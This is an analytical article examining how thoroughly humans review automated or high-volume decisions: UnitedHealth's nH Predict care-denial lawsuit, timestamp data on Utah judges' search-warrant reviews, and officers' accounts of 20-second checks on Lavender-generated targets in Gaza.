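Muney told ProPublica that he had earlier helped build a system for bulk denials at UnitedHealthcare. The main lawsuit against its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, is about a different tool, nH Predict, and patients who were still receiving care. These patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the federal Medicare insurance programme for older people. The plans can cover a nursing-facility stay after a patient leaves hospital.

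naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, uses nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will stay in a facility, based on what happened to similar patients. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with the patients and facilities. They use the estimate to help choose dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs to be there. According to the company, a coordinator can extend the stay on a review date or refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, but cannot end coverage. UnitedHealth says that only the medical directors deny care, and that they do not rely on nH Predict.

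The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth managers left staff little freedom to depart from nH Predict's estimates. It says the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the days projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. The complaint bases its claim about the targets on a November 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT, which had interviewed staff. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies both allegations without giving details.

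A 1% margin on a projected stay of 20 days is less than five hours. If stays last a whole number of days, any change to a projection shorter than 100 days would exceed the margin. The target would therefore either rule out almost every override or apply to the average across many patients. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients with projected stays of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total. A target for the average would allow her ten extra days across all of them. If one patient needed 30 more days, the others would have to leave a total of 20 days early.

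If such a target existed, a close match between projected and actual stays would not show that the projections were accurate or that staff agreed with them, because employees who feared for their jobs would produce the same match with a bad model. The end of coverage also affects when a patient leaves. A family that can't afford $12,000 a month, the low end of what Gene Lokken's family reportedly paid after UnitedHealth stopped covering him, may take the patient home on the day coverage ends. The stay then matches the estimate even if the patient needed to stay longer.

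The match wouldn't prove that staff followed each estimate either. If half of the 50 patients stayed five days longer than projected and the other half left five days earlier, the average stay would match the projection exactly, although no individual stay did. Measuring overrides would require comparing the projected and actual dates for each patient. Even then, coverage could end close to the projected date for an innocent reason, since UnitedHealth says coordinators use the projection to schedule reviews. A better measure would be how often the medical directors extended the stay when a coordinator referred a case to them. If they almost never did, even in cases where independent doctors would have, that would be evidence of nominal review.

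### What the UnitedHealth lawsuit has disclosed

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two claims based on the plaintiffs' insurance contracts continue. UnitedHealth said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs can try to prove that software made them instead. In June, Tunheim confirmed that the remaining claims were limited to breaches of those documents.

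UnitedHealth then asked the court to begin with the narrower issue of whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. A magistrate judge refused in September 2025, and in March 2026 she ordered the company to hand over much more evidence. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and the medical directors involved, going back to November 2017. Those records should help settle whether the 1% target existed. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's source code or underlying data.

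The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the plaintiffs' theory, but UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as its software, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Care after a hospital stay also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where the magistrate judge accepted that UnitedHealth does not use nH Predict. If denials rose just as sharply there, the tool would be a less likely cause.

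The magistrate judge left for a later stage the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for the plaintiffs' request to represent a class.

### The "90% error rate"

The plaintiffs allege in the first paragraph of their complaint that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict "has a 90% error rate". They base this on their belief, stated in paragraph 47, that insurers' internal appeals and administrative law judges reverse over 90% of the denials, but they cite no source for this. UnitedHealth denies the figure and suggests that it describes the whole Medicare Advantage market.

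Even if the figure is right for UnitedHealth, it is a reversal rate, meaning the share of appealed decisions that are overturned. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. They took that number from a study of individual plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, so it may be far off for Medicare Advantage. If both numbers are correct, then out of 100,000 denials, 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody would have checked the other 99,800 denials, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were right, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

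The actual error rate depends on who appeals. If appeals always reach the correct result, then:

reversal rate ÷ (1 − reversal rate) = [error rate ÷ (1 − error rate)] × k

Here, k is how many times more likely a patient is to appeal a wrong denial than a correct one. If 90% of appealed denials are reversed, the left side equals nine. The table shows four error rates that each produce 200 appeals and 180 reversals from 100,000 denials.

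| Error rate among all denials | Wrong denials | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of correct denials appealed | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.36% | 0.04% | 9 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.8% | 0.022% | 81 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 18% | 0.020% | 891 |

The plaintiffs' claim holds only if k is about one, meaning that patients appeal correct and wrong denials equally often. That seems unlikely, because patients and their doctors usually have some idea of whether they have a good case. Darlene Buckner, one of the plaintiffs, had just had open-heart surgery when UnitedHealth refused to cover her rehabilitation. A hospital case worker appealed for her and won the next day. A case worker would have less reason to take up a weak claim. But a k of 891 would require patients to be remarkably good at telling wrong denials from correct ones, so this kind of selection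 probably can't bring the error rate down to 1%.

Selection can also work in the other direction. The patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal, and the plaintiffs say that some died while their appeals were pending. If wrongly denied patients were less likely to appeal than other denied patients, k would be below one and the error rate would be above 90%.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the denial was wrong, either. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when a case reaches an administrative law judge. If so, some of those reversals show only that the company chose to pay a small claim rather than fight it. This allegation helps the plaintiffs explain why so few cases reach the highest level of appeal, but it weakens their use of reversals as a measure of error.

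The 90% figure also omits appeals to Quality Improvement Organizations, the outside bodies where many patients appeal first. It covers only internal appeals and administrative law judges. Two of the plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, repeatedly lost their appeals to these organizations. Glennette Kell won her first in September 2023 and lost her next two weeks later. Lawyers chose these plaintiffs, so their results don't give a reliable reversal rate, but they suggest that the rate differs between stages.

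nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need, and its accuracy depends on how close those estimates are to the actual need. An error rate for denials would not measure that accuracy, because a medical director could wrongly deny coverage after a good estimate or correct a bad one.

Reversal rates are more informative when more people appeal. In 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore overturned about 16% of all refusals. If each reversal corrected a mistake, the share of wrong refusals was between about 16% and 96%. That range is still wide, but its minimum is far more useful than 0.18%. For PxDx, Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so even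 a 90% reversal rate would give a minimum of 4.5%.

An auditor can avoid the selection problem by drawing denials at random, whether or not the patient appealed, and having independent doctors recheck them using the records available at the time. A sample of 400 would normally give an error rate accurate to within about five percentage points. UnitedHealth has agreed or offered to give the plaintiffs a sample of records from the wider group of patients. If that sample is random and includes people who never appealed, the plaintiffs' experts could use it to estimate the actual error rate and replace the 90% figure.

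## Search warrants in Utah: review time compared with length and difficulty

Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds came without any record of how long or difficult each claim was. For search warrants in Utah, de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley had the review time for each case and, for most cases, the document the judge was supposed to read. A police officer asks to search something, and a judge, not a machine, decides whether to allow it. The suspicion of rubber-stamping is the same as with automated decisions, and the researchers tested innocent explanations for fast reviews more thoroughly than journalists or litigants usually can.

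US police generally need a warrant to search a home or phone, or to take a suspected drunk driver's blood. The officer swears a written statement, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause. This is a fairly low standard, which roughly means good reason to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. The suspect doesn't know about the request and can't argue against it, so the judge is often the only person outside law enforcement who checks it before the search.

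### What the clock records

Utah officers submit affidavits through an electronic system, which alerts the judge on call. The recorded review time runs from when the judge opens the affidavit until she approves or denies it, or the officer withdraws it. It includes the time she spends changing the wording of the warrant and clicking through the forms, so it is normally longer than the time she spent reading.

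The timestamps may not capture all the time a judge spends on a warrant. An officer may have phoned the judge beforehand to discuss the case, as Judge Todd Shaughnessy pointed out in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah judges should prove they are really reading search warrants, critics say*, which used an earlier release of timestamps from the same system. But judges told de Figueiredo and his co-authors that they rarely speak to the officer before deciding. Some judges also worried that the software had logged them out halfway through a review and restarted the clock. The researchers found no sign of this, but acknowledge that their version of the data probably wouldn't have shown it.

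The study covers 33,465 reviews between March 2017 and January 2020. Times are in minutes and seconds.

| Outcome | Reviews | Median | Average | Average without the 17 longest reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2:50 | 14:23 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 6:54 | 108:48 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 6:32 | 64:29 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 3:03 | 22:45 | 9:03 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because some files stayed open for hours or days. The longest "review" lasted 181,774 minutes, or 126 days, and adds about 5.4 minutes to the average for all 33,465 reviews, which is more than the typical judge spent on a case. When the authors removed the 17 reviews that lasted over 60 hours, the overall average fell from almost 23 minutes to nine, while the median stayed at 3:03. The nine-minute average is still misleading because it includes files left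 open overnight. The median is a much better guide to the usual review time in a log like this one.

The median says nothing about the extremes, though, and the quickest reviews are the most worrying. Judges finished 3,684 reviews (11%) within a minute.

Judges took more than twice as long to deny a warrant as to approve one, even though a judge can deny a request at the first missing element but must find all of them to approve it. The authors think judges open an affidavit expecting to approve it and slow down if something looks wrong. That seems plausible, but the system also requires a reason for each denial, and the time spent writing it counts as review time. The denied affidavits may also have been longer, but nobody can check because the authors could get the text of only the approved ones.

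### Could the cases simply be easy?

When the authors showed their results to judges and lawyers, many replied that some warrants need very little reading. Shaughnessy had made the same argument, saying police sometimes submit as many as 70 affidavits for one crime scene with only a sentence or two changed, and that he skips to the new part. He also thought judges could read the simple drink-driving requests very quickly.

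Cigna offered the same defence for its batches of denials, but here the researchers could test it. They removed each kind of easy case in turn and recalculated the median time for approvals.

| Approved warrants | Number | Median review time |
|---|---|---|
| All, without the extreme outliers | 29,809 | 2:50 |
| Drink-driving only | 6,256 | 1:58 |
| Without drink-driving | 23,553 | 3:11 |
| First submissions only | 27,637 | 2:53 |
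| Without near-duplicates | 15,967 | 2:38 |

Judges approved drink-driving warrants faster, as Shaughnessy said, but excluding them adds only 21 seconds to the median review time. Excluding resubmissions, where a judge might only need to check that the officer had fixed a fault, adds three seconds.

The test for near-duplicates is less convincing. The researchers compared all the approved affidavits with one another and removed any that shared at least 90% of their words with another. This removed almost half the sample, and the median review time went down instead of up. However, it removed whole groups of similar affidavits, including the first in each group, which a judge would have had to read properly. It also removed affidavits whose near-duplicate had gone to a different judge, perhaps two years earlier, and so would have saved nobody any time. A better test of Shaughnessy's explanation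 would compare the first affidavit in a batch with the later ones that the same judge approved that day.

Easy cases explain more of the very fast reviews than of the median review time. Of the 3,684 reviews that took a minute or less, about half (1,863) were approvals of warrants that were neither for drink-driving nor resubmissions. The rest were drink-driving warrants, resubmissions or reviews that didn't end in approval, so they are poor evidence of careless judging.

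The remaining 1,863 are harder to explain. Their median length was 1,008 words, slightly more than the 979-word median for all approved affidavits. About 37% had a virtually identical counterpart, roughly the same share as among all approved warrants. If judges were fast because they had just read the same text, near-duplicates should be much more common among the fast approvals.

Comparing judges is another way to test the objection. Judges review whatever arrives during their shift, so over time, colleagues in the same district should get a similar mix of cases. Most judges had a median approval time of two to four minutes, but a few had medians of around one minute, and in one district the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the quickest. Easy cases could explain these differences only if the quickest judges got most of them. This is possible to some extent, because officers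 reported that they sometimes hold back a request until a more favourable judge comes on duty.

A judge who reviews warrants quickly may be skilled at it. After controlling for other factors, the authors found that judges who had once been criminal defence lawyers approved warrants more than two minutes faster on average than those who hadn't. They had expected former prosecutors to be faster. They suggest that defence lawyers might have learned which faults to look for, but they do not claim that this is the cause.

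### Whether a judge could have read the affidavit

The length of each approved affidavit and the time spent reviewing it show how fast a judge would have had to read to finish it. An average adult reads non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Lawyers and judges probably read legal documents faster, so the study tested speeds of 350, 450, 550 and 650 words a minute. The highest speed is very generous, since Hashimoto, a linguist, put the upper limit for skimming or scanning at around 500 in *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026), an episode of the podcast Proof Over Precedent. Many approvals were too quick for a judge to have read the whole affidavit even at 650 words a minute.

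The authors conclude from these comparisons that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the affidavits they approved. This is probably true, but three minutes can be enough for a typical warrant if the judge knows what to skip. To read an affidavit of median length in the median time of 2 minutes 50 seconds, a judge would need to read 346 words a minute, which is fast but possible for someone who sees such documents every week. Much of an affidavit is also standard wording or the officer's account of his own experience, known as the "hero statement". The authors used a language model to pick out the facts of each case, which came to 465 words in the median affidavit. At an ordinary 238 words a minute, a judge could read those in just under two minutes and have 53 seconds left to decide.

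One minute is usually too little time to review a warrant application. Among the 1,863 fast approvals, the median review time was 43 seconds and the median affidavit contained 438 words of facts. To read 438 words in 43 seconds, a judge would have to read 611 words a minute, with no time left to decide or click anything. When asked, judges disagreed about whether three minutes was enough for the median warrant, but nearly all were concerned about reviews of a minute or less.

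In one case, an officer asked to enter a property at night without knocking and gave the reasons in a fact-dense affidavit of nearly 2,700 words. A judge approved the request in 46 seconds.

| Reading speed (words a minute) | Time needed for 2,700 words | Words read in 46 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 238 (average adult) | 11:21 | 182 |
| 450 (skimming) | 6:00 | 345 |
| 650 (fastest speed tested) | 4:09 | 498 |

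The judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish the whole document. Two common reasons for a fast review don't apply, because the sample excludes drink-driving warrants and resubmissions. Skipping the standard wording would have saved her only 188 words. Unless she had just read a nearly identical affidavit or talked to the officer on the phone, she can't have read more than about a fifth of the document.

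In principle, reading a fifth could have been enough, because a judge may find probable cause in the first few paragraphs and stop there. The paper replies that later facts can undermine earlier ones, and that a judge who stops early may approve a search for items for which the officer gave no grounds. This reply is especially strong for this warrant because Utah's rules require separate grounds for searching at night, and entering without knocking also needs its own justification. The judge therefore had several findings to make in those 46 seconds.

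### Does a longer affidavit get more time?

If judges read what they approve, longer affidavits should take longer to review. Affidavit length and review time had almost no correlation. The coefficient was 0.069, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect one, and 0.066 when counting only the facts. De Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that this "suggests [the judges] are only doing a perfunctory reading".

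But a regression in the same study estimated the effect of length while holding constant other factors, such as the type of warrant and the judge's experience. It found that each additional word added about a tenth of a second of review time, or a minute for every 600 words.

The two results sound contradictory, but they measure different things. The regression estimates how many seconds a word adds. The correlation measures how well length predicts the time, so it also depends on how much the times vary for other reasons. In the simplest case, with only length and time:

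correlation = seconds per word × (spread of lengths ÷ spread of times)

where spread means the standard deviation. Suppose the lengths have a standard deviation of 1,400 words and the times one of 40 minutes, or 2,400 seconds. (Both figures are invented.) If each word adds a tenth of a second, the correlation is 0.1 × 1,400 ÷ 2,400, or about 0.06. The longest approvals in the data lasted almost two days, so a few unattended files could hide a real effect of length. The authors rejected the average because of such files, but a standard correlation has the same weakness. Ranking the reviews from shortest to longest and correlating the ranks would largely avoid it.

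Differences between types of crime also suggest that judges spend more time on longer affidavits. The median affidavit about a motor-vehicle offence had 659 words, and the median approval took 1 minute 58 seconds. For vice and morals offences, the figures were both about twice as high, at 1,416 words and 3 minutes 49 seconds. But the pattern isn't consistent. Affidavits in the "other crimes" group were about 250 words longer than those for property crimes, but judges spent only three seconds more on them. A plot of affidavits of up to 2,000 words against reviews of up to ten minutes, which excludes the unattended files, still shows no clear pattern.

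A near-zero correlation is weak evidence that judges ignore the contents of warrant applications. The regression is in some ways more informative. If an extra 600 words adds only one minute to the review, judges go through the added text about as fast as people scan a page for a particular word.

### What the fast approvals contained

None of this shows that the judges approved searches they should have refused. Finding out requires reading the affidavits. The researchers read 231 approved warrants chosen at random, then another 40 from the 1,863 fast approvals.

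The researchers expected most of the 231 warrants to be sound, and most were, but several had very weak grounds. In one case, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA from both people in the car. Presumably the police hoped to match it to traces on the gun, but the affidavit said only that the DNA was "evidence of illegal conduct". In another, an officer had traced a child-abuse video to one internet subscriber and got permission to search everybody living in the house.

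The 40 fast approvals had similar problems, including several requests for broad access to phones or other digital data without enough facts to support them. One was approved in 39 seconds. An officer investigating possible drug offences had filled in the form wrongly, so the warrant said "a rose gold iPhone" where it should have named a place or a person. The judge approved it without changing the wording. On its face, the warrant let police seize any rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector, no matter who owned it.

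The judge could have detected this error from the document itself. The authors think it was probably harmless, since the officer knew whose phone he wanted. It is also an odd example of the effect of speed, because the affidavit contained only four sentences of facts, which anyone can read in 39 seconds. The review might well have passed a reading-speed test even though the judge missed the mistake.

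The authors don't report what share of the warrants in either sample should have failed, so their reading can't show whether fast approvals contain more errors than slow ones. They also knew which 40 had taken less than a minute, so they may have judged those more harshly. A fairer comparison would mix fast and slow approvals, hide the review times, and have experienced judges mark the ones they would refuse.

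That would also help with the biggest limitation the study repeatedly acknowledges, which is that nobody knows how long a proper review takes or how many requests should fail. Surveys suggest judges are unlikely to agree. In a 1982 survey, judges' answers about how certain they had to be to find probable cause ranged from 10% to 90%.

### What approval rates hide

Utah's approval rates of over 93% on first submission and 98% in the end leave out requests that officers withdrew. Including them lowers the rates to 90% and 97%. This matters because an officer may withdraw a request because he expects the judge to refuse it. The median withdrawal came six and a half minutes after a judge opened the file, so some officers may have been responding to a judge's objection, although the log doesn't record their reasons.

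About ten of every 100 warrant requests failed the first time because the judge denied them or the officer withdrew them. About seven of those ten were approved after officers resubmitted them, so the final approval rate of 97% doesn't show that they first failed. It is unknown what the officers changed, because the researchers couldn't get the rejected versions.

Other corrections do not appear in the log. Officers learn what judges accept and have little reason to submit anything else. In some districts, a prosecutor commonly checks the affidavit first. A judge can also narrow the wording of a warrant before signing it, which the system counts as an approval. Researchers could count how often this happens by comparing the warrant the officer requested with the one the judge signed.

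The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers secret government requests for surveillance, has measured this kind of hidden revision. The court was notorious for approving more than 99% of applications. In October 2013, its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, wrote to members of Congress that this figure covered only final applications. According to the text of the letter in Vote Smart's *FISA Court*, the government altered many applications before that stage, or never formally submitted them, often after learning that a judge would probably refuse. From July to September 2013, 24.4% of matters "ultimately involved substantive changes" because of the court's questions or actions. The court did not count corrections of typing errors, according to Lawfare.

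If that quarter was typical, the court rejected fewer than ten of every 1,000 applications but changed about 244. An override rate based on final decisions would be below 1%, while one that counted revisions would be around 24%. In his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, Walton (2013) said he had every reason to think the three months were typical, but warned that deciding whether a change was substantial and whether the court had caused it could be "a judgment call".

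The 24.4% also combines changes to what the court authorised with changes to the information the government provided. An application that gained an explanatory paragraph could count the same as one that lost half its targets. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the figure was "practically useless" without knowing what kind of resistance the court had offered. His judgement is a bit harsh, because the figure does show that the 99% was a bad measure of how often the court intervened, though it can't show whether the interventions were any good.

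The denials and resubmissions in Utah are enough to rule out the idea that judges in general approve everything automatically, and the study reaches the same conclusion. It raises more suspicion about individual judges. Most denied at least 4% or 5% of requests, while some approved nearly all of them. A very high approval rate is more suspicious when a judge has decided more cases, and the study included any judge with more than 30 decisions. If 5% of requests deserve denial, a careful judge with 31 cases would still have a 20% chance of finding nothing to deny (0.95³¹). With 281 cases, the average in the study, the chance is less than one in a million.

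### Judges' replies and proposed reforms

Michael Drechsel, a Utah court administrator, told The Salt Lake Tribune that review time was the wrong thing to measure. He said the important question was whether judges approved searches without probable cause, and the courts hadn't seen evidence of that. He was right about the question, but the courts were not well placed to see such evidence. The judge who approves a warrant usually doesn't handle the prosecution that follows, so she may never hear that the warrant was faulty. Defendants also rarely get evidence thrown out. In an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in three other states, they succeeded in 0.69% of cases.

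Steven Burton, of the state's association of criminal defence lawyers, objected that a judge who approves a valid warrant without reading it is right only by coincidence. His group and the Libertas Institute, a think tank, wanted a law requiring judges to identify the part of the affidavit that showed probable cause, for example by highlighting it. Unlike a timestamp, this would at least prove that the judge had found the relevant passage.

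De Figueiredo and his co-authors argue against a minimum review time. It would make officers wait longer, and judges could meet it by leaving the file open. They prefer random audits, in which other judges re-examine a sample of decisions. On the podcast, de Figueiredo said that Kentucky had set up specialist warrant courts after police killed Breonna Taylor during a raid in Louisville, and that he thought the state had also introduced randomised audits.

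An audit in Utah could start with the approved affidavits, which the courts already keep. Checking the denials would require a change in record-keeping. The state's public safety department said it deletes electronic warrant files after 21 days, and the courts said they don't keep denied affidavits.

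## Military targeting in Gaza: a twenty-second figure from testimony

The best-known review time from the war in Gaza, 20 seconds per target, comes from one Israeli officer's memory, whereas the Utah researchers had timestamps for more than 33,000 reviews. The officer gave the figure to +972 Magazine and its sister site, Local Call, for their joint investigation, *Lavender* (2024). *Lavender* draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war, which began after the Hamas-led attack on Israel of October 7, 2023. All six had first-hand experience of using AI to find people to kill, and all spoke anonymously.

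### What the officers said about Lavender

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An analyst first had to cross-check the evidence that the person held such a position, then find out where he lived and when he was there. After October 7, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, whatever his rank. There were tens of thousands of them, too many to investigate this way, so the army turned to a system called Lavender.

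Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be an active militant. The army had trained it on data about known militants, and it looked for other people with similar characteristics, such as patterns of communication. Anyone with a high enough rating became a potential target.

The article's best-known figures come from different people and describe different things.

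| Figure | Who gave it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds per target | B., a senior officer | The time he usually spent confirming that a target was male |
| 37,000 people | Four of the officers | How many people Lavender marked (at its peak, according to B.) |
| 10% wrong | Several officers, describing an internal army check | The share of errors in a random sample of several hundred people |

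B. said he did "dozens" of these checks a day and added no value except as a stamp of approval. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups have no female fighters. B. pointed out that it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. He gave twenty seconds as his normal practice, although *Signals in the Noise* makes it sound like a minimum.

The number of people Lavender marked, 37,000, depended on where officers set the threshold. B. said officers were under constant pressure to produce more targets and lowered the threshold on days when they ran short. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

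The 10% comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined a sample by hand and found that Lavender had classified 90% of the people in it correctly. The army then approved Lavender for general use, and officers no longer had to find out why it had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. B. said they had made fuller checks at first but dropped them because the system was usually right.

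If the officers are right, the army had measured Lavender's accuracy and cut back the review knowing that about one target in ten was wrong. One officer defended this choice, saying that in wartime nobody has time to investigate every junior militant and that the army had to accept the errors.

### How this evidence differs from a log

B.'s 20 seconds is a typical time recalled from memory, whereas the log in the New Jersey debt-collection case timed one particular file. His figure may be rough, since he also said that the check took "just a few seconds". Nobody has published times for other officers or for individual targets, so there is no median and no way to tell how many people were checked for longer.

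The daily count doesn't support B.'s 20-second figure either, though it is consistent with it. If "dozens" meant 60 targets, he would have spent only 20 minutes a day on these checks at that rate. An eight-hour day would have allowed up to eight minutes per target, 24 times his figure.

The 20 seconds also cover only one stage. According to the officers, software then tracked the man until he came home, and someone chose a bomb and considered how many civilians the strike would kill. These later steps don't make up for a short check, because a person estimating how many civilians are in a house takes it for granted that the target is a militant. He may call off a strike on a wrongly marked man because too many children are at home, and never discover the mistake.

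It is also unclear how long the practice lasted, because the sources' accounts don't fit together well. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Others said the army approved Lavender's general use about two weeks in, and one said officers began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks later. The sources agreed that the army had stopped mass-producing such targets by the time the article appeared.

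Officers who talk to journalists are not a random sample, and B. said he came forward partly because he thought the bombing had made Israelis less safe. But he also defended Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. His account of his own conduct was unflattering, which makes it less likely that he invented the 20-second figure to discredit the system. The Guardian's report is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it (Fortune, 2024).

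### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definition. A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, adds that a second intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding and that an operational commander then decides whether to strike. It also says that appearing in Lavender is not enough on its own to identify someone as a target.

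These statements set out rules but don't give the time analysts spent on each person or the share of suggestions they rejected. The rejection rate would be especially useful. If Lavender was wrong about one person in ten and analysts examined the evidence, they should have rejected a noticeable share of the men it marked. If they rejected almost nobody except women, that would support B.'s account. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic who has defended the army's process, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes send back targets proposed by a machine, but that could mean one target in five or one in 5,000.

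Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, tries to reconcile the two sides in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). He suggests that the IDF correctly describes what the tools were for and how the process should work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. He also notes that the IDF hasn't explicitly denied the 20-second figure. This is plausible, but it doesn't resolve the whole conflict. According to +972's sources, the army had authorised officers to check only the target's sex when the target was a junior militant, which the IDF says its rules forbid. The sources were therefore not just describing officers who broke the rules under pressure.

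Elliott also cites the Israeli air force's announcement that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty to review them and doubts that so few people could have done it diligently. His numbers would give each lawyer up to 1,000 seconds per target, or almost 17 minutes. That may well be too little for a decision that could kill a family, but it is 50 times as long as B.'s check. The estimate also covers lawyers rather than intelligence officers like B., and a period before the army approved Lavender for general use.

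Cox, a former military lawyer, replied below the article that armies don't need a lawyer to review every target, and that Elliott had put too much trust in unnamed sources. Elliott accepts that the air force had probably validated some of the targets before the war. Either point would make the number of strikes weaker evidence of the time anyone spent on them.

Some evidence about the tool doesn't depend on the six officers. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff rank the results and set a threshold. This appears to conflict with the IDF's statement to the Guardian that it doesn't use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. But he also said people make the final decisions, and his lecture doesn't show how long they take. *The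 Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the IDF's systems.

### What a check of sex can catch

B.'s review could catch only mistakes about a target's sex. Twenty seconds is enough to tell whether a voice is male, so the review may have been adequate for that purpose. But according to the officers, Lavender also sometimes mistakenly marked militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

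Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, in line with the reported 10%. An officer then removes every woman and approves every man. The number of errors the officer catches depends on how many of the 100 are women, which nobody has published.

| Women among the 100 errors | Targets rejected | Errors approved | Error rate among approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
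| 20 | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. If he is right and the 10% includes such cases, fewer than half of the people wrongly marked were women, so more than 5% of the approved targets would still be wrong even if reviewers rejected every woman.

The numbers in the table would not change if the officer spent 20 minutes on each voice. A different check might do much better in the same 20 seconds. For example, if the army had a recording of the militant, an officer could compare it with the voice on the phone and might notice that a different man was speaking.

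The override rate would be misleading here as well. With 50 women among the errors, the officer rejects 5% of all targets without looking at the evidence against any man, and an auditor might mistake that rate for a sign of real scrutiny. To find out whether the review protected men, the auditor would need the rejection rate for men, or could place some men whom the army knew to be civilians among the targets (without letting any strike go ahead) and see whether officers caught them.

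### What the 10% leaves out

The 10% error rate may not hold for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, because the sample came from one moment and officers kept moving the threshold. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker ratings, and Lavender was probably wrong about a larger share of them. Even if the rate did hold, the resulting 3,700 wrongly marked people couldn't be read as a death toll, because the article doesn't report how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

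The error rate also depends on what counted as an error. +972 says that the other 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing, but by its own account the sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. A police officer might have counted as a correct result. One source said that the people who trained Lavender had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the data. The share of people who were not lawful targets could therefore have been well above 10%.

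The sample may also have missed the mistake B. thought most common. If staff checked only whether the named person belonged to Hamas, they would have counted the name as correct even when somebody else was now carrying his phone.

Finally, the 10% figure doesn't account for the other people in the house. An officer called A. gave the example of a home with one Hamas member and ten civilians. Even if Lavender was right about him, ten of the eleven people killed would be civilians. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses each strike individually.

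### Throughput in the 2026 Iran war

More recent reporting on AI-assisted strikes describes a much faster pace of strikes but gives no measured review times. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran and 13,000 within a month. US forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small", but he didn't give a number.

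Estimating review time per target from the number of strikes also requires the number of reviewers. If 100 analysts shared the first day's 1,000 targets and each worked 12 hours, they had up to 72 minutes per target. Ten analysts would have had about seven minutes. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war started, in which case the first day's total is almost useless for estimating review time.

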